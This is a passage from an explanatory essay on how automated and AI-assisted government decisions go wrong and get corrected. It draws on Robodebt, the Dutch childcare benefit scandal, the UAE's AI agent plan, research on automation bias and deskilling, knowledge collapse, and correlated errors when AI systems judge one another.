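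### When the courts accept the wrong rule

The Australian tribunal often recognized the government's error, but in the Netherlands the highest court for such cases, the Council of State, endorsed its own government's error. For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far too much childcare benefit. A parent who lacked proof of payment for even a small part of her own share of the costs might have to return the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The court upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, until October 2019.

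A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The inquiry blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. Once the highest court had accepted the rule, lower courts followed the precedent, so each new appeal tended to confirm it.

Unlike the Australian systems, the Dutch one included machine learning. A program scored applications for risk and sent those with the highest scores to an official, who was not told why they had been chosen. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. As a result, some groups faced more checks than others, and therefore more of the harsh repayment demands. But people had written and enforced the all-or-nothing rule, so even a perfectly fair program would have ruined some families.

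### What automation added

Staff had occasionally used income averaging before Robodebt, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that their income was steady. Robodebt itself began with a partly manual process in July 2015, a year before the online system was fully running. Automation therefore allowed the government to make an existing mistake far more often.

Before the scheme, staff reviewed roughly 20,000 cases a year, but by late 2016 the online system was starting about 20,000 a week. At that rate, the department could work through its 866,857 possible discrepancies in about 43 weeks instead of about 43 years. It therefore had little time to learn from early complaints before thousands more letters went out.

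Automation also removed the people best placed to notice the problem. An officer who phoned an employer could discover in five minutes that someone had worked for only half the year, but the scheme was supposed to save money by avoiding such calls. When the online system confused people and they rang for help, the department had to bring in many temporary staff, some of whom felt unprepared for the work.

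Adding staff did not correct the rule. From early 2017 the department required a manual step before calculating an averaged debt, but in the three financial years from mid-2017, between about 52 and 66 percent of the scheme's debts still involved averaging, according to the Royal Commission. A person who has to apply a wrong rule provides little more protection than software. She can complain about the rule, as Taylor did, but that only helps if somebody listens.

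The error also looked precise because it was based on the tax office's annual totals, which made people's incomes legible, in Scott's sense, but left out when the money had arrived. A demand for A$7,150 looked like the result of an investigation, which a caseworker's guess about someone's income would not have.

### Where automation has helped

Better data could have prevented much of this harm. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office each time they pay their staff, and since December 2020 the welfare agency has used these reports to fill in people's income, which they can check before submitting. This should prevent many honest mistakes, and the agency no longer needs to guess a fortnight's income from a yearly total.

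Automation can also keep people from losing benefits over a missed form. US states use existing government data to automatically renew many people's coverage under Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. In 2023 federal officials discovered that systems in about 30 states were checking whole families together, although children often qualify at higher incomes than their parents. Many eligible children had lost their insurance. The officials told the states to stop and fix the problem, and within weeks announced that nearly 500,000 people would get their coverage back. Similar errors had spread across many states, but the authorities could also find and correct them on a large scale once someone with the power to act took the problem seriously.

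Human decisions can be arbitrary too. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used New York City records to compare judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. They estimated that using the algorithm could have reduced the number of people jailed by about 42 percent with no increase in missed court dates. Judges had released many defendants whom the algorithm rated as very risky while jailing others who were much safer. This was a simulation, and judges may reasonably care about things the simulation left out. But the result suggests that a government that refuses to automate may leave large errors in place. Scattered human errors are also less likely than Robodebt to prompt a public inquiry.

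### The United Arab Emirates' plan

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced the most ambitious plan so far, which is to move 50 percent of government sectors, services and operations within two years to AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little human direction. The Government of Dubai Media Office says the government will redesign policies and procedures around what AI can do, and that it expects lower costs, higher productivity and faster services. A taskforce led by the minister of cabinet affairs oversees the work. News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026) reports that the agents will also make decisions.

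The government's next announced steps were mostly preparations. The cabinet approved a list of federal services for the first phase, covering citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees. A month after the first announcement, it approved a strategy for ministries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Advances Agentic AI Agenda With Federal Framework for Ministries*. These steps do not show how many services AI agents already run. The 50 percent target is also hard to interpret, because renewing a driving licence and refusing a residence permit might each count as one service.

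Agents could do some of this work better than the Australian systems did. An LLM can explain a decision in Urdu or Tagalog at any hour, and it can ask why someone's income changed halfway through the year. But it is unclear whether people will have a right to human review when an agent refuses them. People can ask a court to annul an administrative decision, but few will sue over a small benefit or fine.

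The UAE has fewer other channels for correcting mistakes. Voters cannot remove the government, and journalists and campaigners have much less freedom to criticize it than those in Australia had to criticize Robodebt. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners. They can leave, but those whose right to stay depends on a permit have good reason not to complain loudly.

Government bodies will also have an incentive to move fast, since the UAE plans to assess them on how quickly they adopt AI. Robodebt's managers were under similar pressure to deliver savings, and bad news about the scheme threatened their targets. The UAE could reduce this danger by also grading each body on how many wrong decisions it finds and how quickly it corrects them.

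## Do people keep using their own judgement when AI advises them?

Lawyers, caseworkers and tribunal members spotted the error in Robodebt, but officials ignored them. AI advice could weaken error correction at an earlier step, because people may stop spotting errors. They may accept wrong advice, lose the skill to recognize it, or come to think so much alike that nobody objects. The evidence that people accept wrong advice is strong, but the evidence that they lose skills or come to think alike is mixed.

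### Accepting wrong advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, but do not decide claims. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP's rules. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 percent.

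Caseworkers who saw no chatbot suggestions got 49 percent of the questions right. Those with the best chatbots, which were at least 96 percent accurate, got 76 percent right, and even those with the worst chatbots got 57 percent. But individual wrong suggestions sharply reduced accuracy. On 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38 percent without any suggestion and about half that with the wrong one. The drop was largest on easy questions, where caseworkers without suggestions were right three-quarters of the time and a wrong suggestion cut that by about two-thirds.

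On easy questions, right suggestions raised accuracy by only about 10 percentage points, so a chatbot would have to be right more than four-fifths of the time to avoid lowering accuracy on them. On hard questions, a right suggestion raised accuracy by 45 points and a wrong one lowered it by only about 9, so even a chatbot that was right one time in five would help. These figures are rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy, but they suggest that an agency could do better by offering AI advice only on questions its staff find hard.

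The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, and their agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. They also rejected a lot of good advice, answering only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly even when the chatbot was always right. A human check corrects errors only if people reject wrong advice more often than right advice, and general warnings to trust AI less would not teach them to do that. However, Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to use outside tools such as Google, which they might normally use to check suggestions at work.

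Doctors have similar difficulties. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. The drop was smaller among very experienced radiologists, from 82 to 46 percent.

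Training people about AI may not be enough to keep them using their own judgement. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, they diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 percent did. Those whose advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free advice.

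People may behave differently in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot. A program trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the trial did not test deliberate errors, so it does not show what the doctors would have done with bad advice.

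Professionals also make many mistakes on their own. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), doctors without AI advice chose the best treatment in only 47 percent of 225 decisions about complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Advice that is often wrong could still improve on that record. But if many doctors follow the same wrong suggestion, comparing their decisions will not reveal the mistake.

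### Losing the skill to notice errors

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths, including adenomas, which can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the search. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after doctors began using it for other patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent to about 22 percent. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* also reports this fall, from an early version of the results.

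This observational study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients may have changed between the two periods. The workload also rose, from 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 1,382 in the three months after, including those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

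| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in polyp detection in either group between the first phase, before AI, and the last phase, after it. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish fall corresponds to a ratio of about 0.72, just outside that range. The Norwegian results are therefore hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish one, though a smaller loss remains possible.

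The Norwegian study also lacked a control group, and three of its inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Its results are not exactly comparable with those of the Polish study, because it measured polyps and the Polish study measured adenomas. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even linked early training with AI to better colonoscopies later, but it covered only six doctors.

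How people use AI may matter more than whether they use it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on skills, cites an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without AI. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely avoided this harm. These students were still learning, whereas the Polish doctors already had the skill. An agency may face both problems if experienced staff lose the ability to decide claims by hand and new staff never gain it. It could check for this by regularly giving staff a few old claims to decide without AI.

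### Losing disagreement

Using AI to produce ideas often improves each person's work while making different people's work more alike. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported an experiment in which 293 people wrote very short stories, and some of them could get ideas from an LLM. Readers rated stories about 8 percent more novel when the writer could get up to five AI ideas than when the writer had no AI. But the stories written with AI were more similar to one another.

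Lennart Meincke and colleagues found a similar loss of variety in 2025 when they analysed earlier brainstorming experiments. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine people who used ChatGPT independently named their toys "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Unlike a creative task, though, a legal question may have only one acceptable answer. If a hundred benefit officers use AI and all interpret a rule correctly, their agreement is an improvement.

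AI can also influence people's opinions, and differences of opinion can help expose errors. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an LLM writing assistant set to favour one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a much longer experiment, in which 3,160 people used an AI assistant on a platform the researchers provided. For 1,422 of them, the assistant covertly argued for one side on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up. If they had started with a clear opinion, it argued for the opposite side. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly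 persuasive conversation moved them by 21. A hidden slant in a popular assistant may therefore do little to make political views converge. Officials who ask an AI how to decide a case are in a different position, because they want its opinion and have a reason to act on it.

### Have AI errors spread to human forecasters?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, by Theodor Spiro, tested whether people have absorbed the errors that AI systems share. It used 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events such as elections and scientific advances. The outcomes were all known by the end of 2025. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each event. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a model that gave 70 percent to an event that did not happen had an error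 of 0.7.

As mentioned earlier, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three together are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The correlation barely changed, at 0.78. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen.

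However, unpredictable outcomes must account for some of the 0.77, just as hard questions can raise the correlation between models' errors on benchmarks. If two people who have never met each give a 50 percent chance of heads on a hundred coin tosses, their errors will be perfectly correlated, because the coin determines both. The models may also have erred together partly because they all saw only each question and its background, while human forecasters could follow the news. This difference in information could also help explain why Metaculus's combined human forecast was much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model.

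To look for AI influence on people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. He compared the human forecast just before that month with the one three months later and fitted this equation:

change in forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (AI forecast − old forecast)

The β₁ term accounts for people moving towards the truth as news arrives, and the β₂ term measures further movement towards the AI forecast. Human forecasts moved in the AI's direction, with a correlation of 0.20, but most of this reflected movement towards the truth. The estimate of β₂ was 0.023, so if the AI forecast was 30 percentage points above the human one, people moved about a further 0.7 points towards it. The plausible range for β₂ ran from −0.027 to 0.073, so the true effect could be zero or about three times the estimate.

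Spiro's test was inconclusive because it had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. He calculated that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. Few people had made ChatGPT part of their forecasting by February 2023, and those who had were using an older model than the ones he tested. Spiro also found no fall in the spread of the human forecasts, but each of those forecasts was a median of many people's, so this does not show whether individuals had begun to agree more.

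Spiro's last test compared human and AI biases by subject. Before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters overestimated the chance of events in technology by 25 percentage points, almost exactly as much as AI models did. Across five subjects, the correlation between human and AI biases was 0.87. For questions resolved after the launch, it fell to −0.28, whereas one would expect it to rise if people were absorbing AI's errors. The fall could easily be chance, because the test covered only five subjects and one of them, health, had only six questions after the launch.

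Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from human writing. If so, AI could make existing mistakes harder to correct, because it may confirm what someone already believes when a colleague might have offered a different view. His tests do not show this happening, though it is plausible. All three models are now old, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled and have public records to protect. A busy official might defer to AI much more readily.

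### When cheap answers reduce new knowledge

Even if AI gives good advice, people who rely on it may stop producing knowledge that others need. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this problem. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns about her patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. She does all the work, but other people get most of the benefit from that addition.

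AI advice about the particular case gives her less reason to make the effort. Each decision may improve at first, but fewer people add to general knowledge, which the AI systems also depend on. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, express the main idea in a simplified equation:

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe

Here G is the stock of general knowledge now, and G′ is the stock next period. A share δ of the stock goes out of date each period, e is people's average effort, and λ is how much each unit of effort adds. Suppose δ and λ are both 0.1. If effort is 0.8, the stock settles at 0.8, where people add as much each period as goes out of date. If AI halves effort to 0.4, the stock gradually falls to 0.4.

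General knowledge may then keep shrinking, because people gain less from effort when they have less general knowledge to combine it with, and so make less effort. In the original model, this spiral can end with no general knowledge at all, which Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar call knowledge collapse. Collapse happens only if the AI is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply when it improves. Beyond some point, greater accuracy can therefore make society worse off in the long run, though it helps each person at the time.

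The model shows that collapse is possible but does not estimate how likely it is. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the result depends most on how strongly people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured. Doctors, for example, may keep learning because their profession requires it or because they are curious. Kallel and El Louadi also object to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge, and AI has already helped scientists design new proteins. In an extension in the original paper, AI generates some knowledge itself, and knowledge falls to a low level but does not disappear. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people who pass on what they know.

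The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT's launch, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable websites. When a programmer gets a private answer from ChatGPT, other people can't read it. But people may be sharing their solutions in private chats and company documents, where researchers cannot count them, or spending the time they save on harder problems that produce new knowledge.

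Centralization could make the problem worse. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to compare one global AI system that pools what people know with separate systems trained on local or specialized data. Replacing the separate systems with the global one made people in the model worse at learning about at least one subject, though they could still learn more about others. An AI system that updates too quickly also may not reliably improve what people learn.

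Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model supports drastic policies. The MIT Stone Center describes a temporary ban on AI agents to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent limit on their accuracy. Limiting accuracy would mean deliberately giving people worse advice, which is hard to justify when nobody has measured the model's main quantity. In the model, better sharing of human knowledge always helps. Publishing tribunal decisions, as Australia now does with important ones, is a much less risky way to improve that sharing.

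### Does AI degrade institutions?

Hartzog and Silbey (2026), two law professors at Boston University, make the broadest case that AI weakens human checks. *How AI Destroys Institutions* defines institutions as the shared norms of a field such as medicine, law or journalism. It argues that institutions last because people pass on expertise, question decisions and adapt the rules, and that AI damages all three even when people use it as intended.

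They describe three kinds of damage. AI undermines expertise because people hand over tasks they would have learned from and used to teach others. It also hides choices that people should debate. For example, a patient whose insurer uses AI to refuse to cover a bill may learn that she has to pay but not which rule the insurer applied. Finally, AI isolates people by replacing conversations in which colleagues would have argued and learned to work together.

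Hartzog and Silbey's example of a valuable dissenter is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. They argue that an AI system has nothing at stake and that its objections would carry no weight. Replacing people who might object would be a real loss, but human objections often carry little weight too, as Robodebt's critics discovered. An agency could give an AI system's warnings more weight by requiring a named official to answer each one in writing.

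AI will not necessarily degrade institutions. The evidence on skill loss is mixed, and people working with AI can become better at spotting errors. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found 29 percent more breast cancers than those working in the usual way, and their reading workload fell by 44 percent. The AI marked suspicious areas and ranked mammograms by risk, so that two radiologists read the riskiest ones and one read the rest. In the earlier experiment with planted errors, radiologists read every mammogram alone with a suggested rating in front of them. The difference in results suggests that agencies should consider where to use AI in their work at least as carefully as whether to use it.

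According to Jotwell, Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, replied to Hartzog and Silbey that they compare flawed AI with an ideal of how institutions are supposed to work. Many people with a legal problem have no lawyer, so their real choice is between imperfect AI help and no help. In his review for Jotwell, Paul Horwitz thinks this reply partly misses the point, because Hartzog and Silbey care about institutions' norms and relationships as well as their services. But he adds that trust in institutions was falling long before AI, and he sees AI as making an existing problem worse.

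Insurance appeals show why Perlman's comparison matters. In 2023, Americans with health insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1 percent of refused claims, according to KFF, a health research organization. Insurers reversed 44 percent of the refusals that people appealed. If AI makes it easy to write a good appeal, many more people could get a wrong refusal corrected, and insurers would learn about faults in their rules much sooner. Free tools that draft these appeals already exist.

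There is less evidence on how well these tools work. DoNotPay, a chatbot built on fixed rules, had helped people overturn 160,000 parking tickets in London and New York by 2016, according to its founder. The company later advertised a "robot lawyer", and US regulators penalized it in 2025 because it had never tested whether the tool's work matched a lawyer's. Wrong advice can also discourage people from appealing. If a benefit agency wrongly refuses a claim because of a model's answer, a claimant who asks the same model whether the refusal was correct may get the same wrong answer.

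## Could a centralized AI system find and correct its own errors?

An agency that runs a shared AI system can check it in ways it could not check a thousand caseworkers. It can rerun millions of old cases, measure how often the system errs, and fix a fault in every office at once. But it will find an error only if the error shows up in its data, its tests measure the right thing, and whoever checks the results does not share the system's blind spot.

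### The case for one system

People who judge similar cases often reach very different decisions. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami's immigration court had a 5 percent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) estimated that for about 23 percent of applicants for US disability insurance, the decision depended on which examiner handled the claim. Private firms have the same problem. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an insurer that asked its underwriters to price the same cases. Two underwriters' prices typically differed by 55 percent, about five times what the executives had expected.

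A consistent system can also be wrong, but a consistent error is easier to remove. Statisticians split the average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is how much the errors vary from case to case. Suppose officials who estimate hours of home care are 2 hours too low on average, with noise of 10 hours. Their average squared error is 4 + 100 = 104. A shared system that is 5 hours too low on average, with noise of 1 hour, has an average squared error of 25 + 1 = 26. It gives nearly every patient too few hours, yet it is usually closer to the right figure than an official would be. Once the agency discovers the bias, it can add 5 hours to every result and reduce the average squared error to 1, whereas no such adjustment would remove the officials' noise.

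A large number of cases also makes errors easier to measure. In the earlier example of a disability benefit, each office handled 20 claims a year from people whose illness comes and goes. If a review finds that an office got 30 percent of its 20 decisions wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be from 10 to 50 percent. A review of 2,000 decisions by one system would narrow the range to 28 to 32 percent. A ministry could pool the offices' records too, but the total would mix a hundred different ways of deciding.

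Testers can also change one detail of a claim, such as the applicant's name or one month of paid work, and see whether the answer changes. This test doesn't work on a caseworker who has already decided the claim, because they cannot look at it afresh. LLMs are not perfectly consistent, as the experiment that reversed the order of résumés showed, but an agency can measure the inconsistency by giving the system the same case many times in different forms. Before releasing a fix, the agency can rerun last year's claims to see which other decisions would change.

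### Outcomes that nobody sees

All these tests need a record of which decisions were right, and that record is often missing for people who were refused. Suppose a lender's model predicts that 20 percent of seasonal workers will default, when the true figure is 5 percent. The lender rejects anyone whose predicted risk is above 10 percent, so no seasonal worker gets a loan, and the lender never collects the repayment data that would show the prediction was wrong. If the model instead predicts 5 percent for a group that defaults 20 percent of the time, the lender loses money and soon discovers the error.

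The lender can therefore learn from its data that it approved someone who defaulted, but not that it rejected someone who would have repaid. Its accuracy reports may look excellent because they cover only the loans it made, and collecting more of the same data will not reveal the mistaken rejections. A rival with a different model might lend to seasonal workers, and their repayments would then appear in credit records that other lenders can see. If every lender uses the same model, none of them makes those loans, so there are no repayments to record.

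Benefit agencies also have more trouble detecting wrong refusals than wrong payments, because a refused claim is closed without the payment trail that auditors can follow. Waiting will not reveal the mistake, so the agency has to send someone to investigate the claim again. State unemployment agencies in the United States already do this with random samples of both refused and paid claims, so governments can get evidence of wrong refusals if they pay for it.

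Inconsistent human decisions sometimes produce this evidence by accident. In the New York bail study, lenient judges had released people whom strict judges would have jailed, so the study could estimate how similar jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Maestas and colleagues used differences between disability examiners in the same way. This variation is unfair to the people who get the strict judge, but it shows what happens when similar people receive different decisions. A perfectly consistent system would remove both the unfairness and the evidence, unless its managers deliberately varied some decisions.

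### A measure that captures what matters

Even with complete records, the agency will not find an error if it measures the wrong outcome. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. It scored patients by predicting their future medical costs, which it did about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

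The company could have tested its cost predictions for years without finding the problem. The outside researchers found it because they had access to medical records and compared the scores with how sick patients were. After that, the system was fairly easy to repair, even though it was used across the country. The researchers worked with the company on a version that cut the bias by 84 percent.

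An AI system might help to identify its own errors, for example by reading every complaint and pointing out harms that its designers had not measured. Officials would still have to accept that those harms were errors. Robodebt's managers were trying to save money, and a system that improved itself to meet that goal might have learned to pursue debts more aggressively.

### When AI checks AI

Using a second AI system as the checker is cheap, but the checker may have the same faults as the system it checks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a formula that allows for accuracy:

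κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would give the same answer. Two unrelated models that are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions would both be right 64 percent of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1 percent of the time. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 80 percent of the questions, κ is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

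Nine models judged 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, marking each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct one. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it. One Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51 percent to the smaller Qwen model's 41 percent.

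Models similar to the judge might also have earned higher marks because they were more accurate. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks fell from an average of 0.84 to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. As in the leaderboard study, some of the measured similarity may come from wrong answers that are easy to mistake for right ones. This makes little difference for a judge, because it will tend to approve a wrong answer if it would make the same mistake. The models in this study date from 2024, but the three 2026 judges described earlier also made strongly correlated errors.

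Goel and colleagues found that differences between models can also be useful in training. Strong models trained on weaker models' answers improved most on tasks where the two differed most.

An imperfect checker is still worth having. If a system makes 5,000 mistakes a year and a checker catches half of them, 2,500 people get a better decision. The danger is that the other 2,500 mistakes now carry a second system's approval. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that when systems make the same mistake, their agreement can look exactly like successful confirmation. It recommends treating unanimous agreement on unclear or unfamiliar cases as a warning sign, and combining AI judges with human review and rule-based checks. An agency can measure how good a checker is by planting errors for it to find, but this tests only for the kinds of error that somebody has thought of.

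### What several models can learn from one set of data

Training more models on the same data can reduce some shared errors but not others. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how likely it is that models trained on one dataset all make the same mistake, as when five banks' models all wrongly reject the same applicant. It traces such failures to two sources.

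One source is missing data. Suppose that 1 borrower in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group that reliably repays. The chance that a random dataset of n people includes nobody from that group is:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The chance that the group is missing from the dataset is about 37 percent with 1,000 people and 0.7 percent with 5,000. If the group is missing, none of the five models has any evidence that its members repay, nor would a sixth. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for some problems, every learning method needs an amount of data that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ) to reduce the chance of a shared failure to γ.

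The other source is chance in training. Many training methods involve random choices, such as the order of the examples. If most of those choices lead to the right answer for an applicant, the five banks can each train a model on the same data with new random choices, and the models will rarely all be wrong about her.

The theorem requires a stable training method. If its random choices stay fixed, two different samples of data must lead to the same answer for her with a probability of at least 1 − ρ. Let q be the chance that a single model gets her wrong, which must be less than half. Then, for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets, the chance that all k models get her wrong is no more than:

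(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

If q is 0.1, ρ is 0.01 and there are five banks, the limit is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. This limit holds for at least 90 percent of possible datasets, and the theorem guarantees nothing for the rest.

Training each bank's model on separate data works much better. If each bank had its own independent sample of the same size, the chance that all five would fail her would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Stable training methods also need a lot of extra data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend dividing the data among the models unless stability is valuable for other reasons. They argue that even with a fixed amount of data, training two models on separate halves often makes a joint failure less likely than training one model on all the data and using it twice.

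But each of those two models may be less accurate than the single one, so more applicants might be wrongly rejected once even as fewer are rejected everywhere. Borrowers could be better off, since they can try another bank. People claiming benefits would be helped only if the second model heard their appeals. The theorems cover yes-or-no predictions, and Cohen and colleagues largely leave models that share pretrained parts to future work. LLMs trained on much of the same internet text may be hard to make independent in this way.

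### Two suppliers, one judgement

Buying from two suppliers restores redundancy, which protects an agency well if one supplier has an outage or raises its prices, but it may not provide two independent judgements. The suppliers may have trained their models on the same text, started from the same base model or used one model's answers to train another. The agency makes the judgements more alike by giving both models the same instructions and file. If the file puts a woman's earnings in the wrong months, both models will probably miscalculate her benefit.

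People who work independently can also make errors on the same parts of a problem. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program was very reliable, but across a million tests, two or more programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

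The agency should therefore choose the second supplier whose system catches the most of the first system's mistakes on old cases. This makes the safeguard more expensive, because systems with more independent errors disagree more often, and people have to review each disagreement. But if the two systems rarely disagree, the second may be doing little to catch the first one's mistakes.

An ensemble provides the same kind of redundancy inside one system. Ensembles did well in the hiring simulations described earlier, but the simulated members made independent errors. Real LLMs tend to make the same errors, so a panel of them provides far fewer independent votes than it has members. A small ensemble that includes a different kind of model, such as a statistical model trained on the agency's own verified cases, may be a better choice than nine LLMs. The whole ensemble can still fail if the same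 faulty instruction or record reaches every member.

### Random decisions and gradual rollouts

Making some decisions at random restores the exploration that independent lenders or caseworkers provide by disagreeing. The lender in the earlier example could approve 500 of its rejected applicants at random. If 50 of them are seasonal workers, about ten will default if the model is right, but only two or three will if the true default rate is 5 percent. If 100 of the 500 default at a loss of €2,000 each, the trial would cost €200,000, minus the interest from everyone who repaid.

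Some evidence for this approach comes from hiring. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman used a large company's records to compare ways of choosing applicants for interviews. An algorithm that gave extra credit to applicants about whom it was uncertain chose a better and more diverse group of candidates than the company's recruiters did. An ordinary algorithm also chose better candidates, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. The study analyzed past data, so the company did not hire people this way.

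A government can investigate a random selection of refused benefit claims in full. This takes staff time but treats nobody worse than before, whereas refusing benefits at random to people who qualify would be hard to justify.

A gradual rollout with comparison groups helps people notice errors, as Popper hoped piecemeal reform would. From 2007, Indiana replaced much of its local welfare casework with call centres and online processing run by IBM, switching a group of counties at a time. About a third of the counties had not switched when the state cancelled the contract in 2009. Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer later used this difference between counties to measure the effects. One year after a county switched, enrolment had fallen by 15 percent in food assistance, 24 percent in cash assistance and 4 percent in Medicaid.

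If every county had changed on the same day, these effects would have been much harder to separate from those of the recession. But the precise estimates came many years too late for the people who lost benefits. A gradual rollout protects people only if someone compares the groups while it is still under way and can stop it. It also requires running two systems at once, and if the new one is better, people in the last districts have to wait for it.

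### Appeals, staff and an off switch

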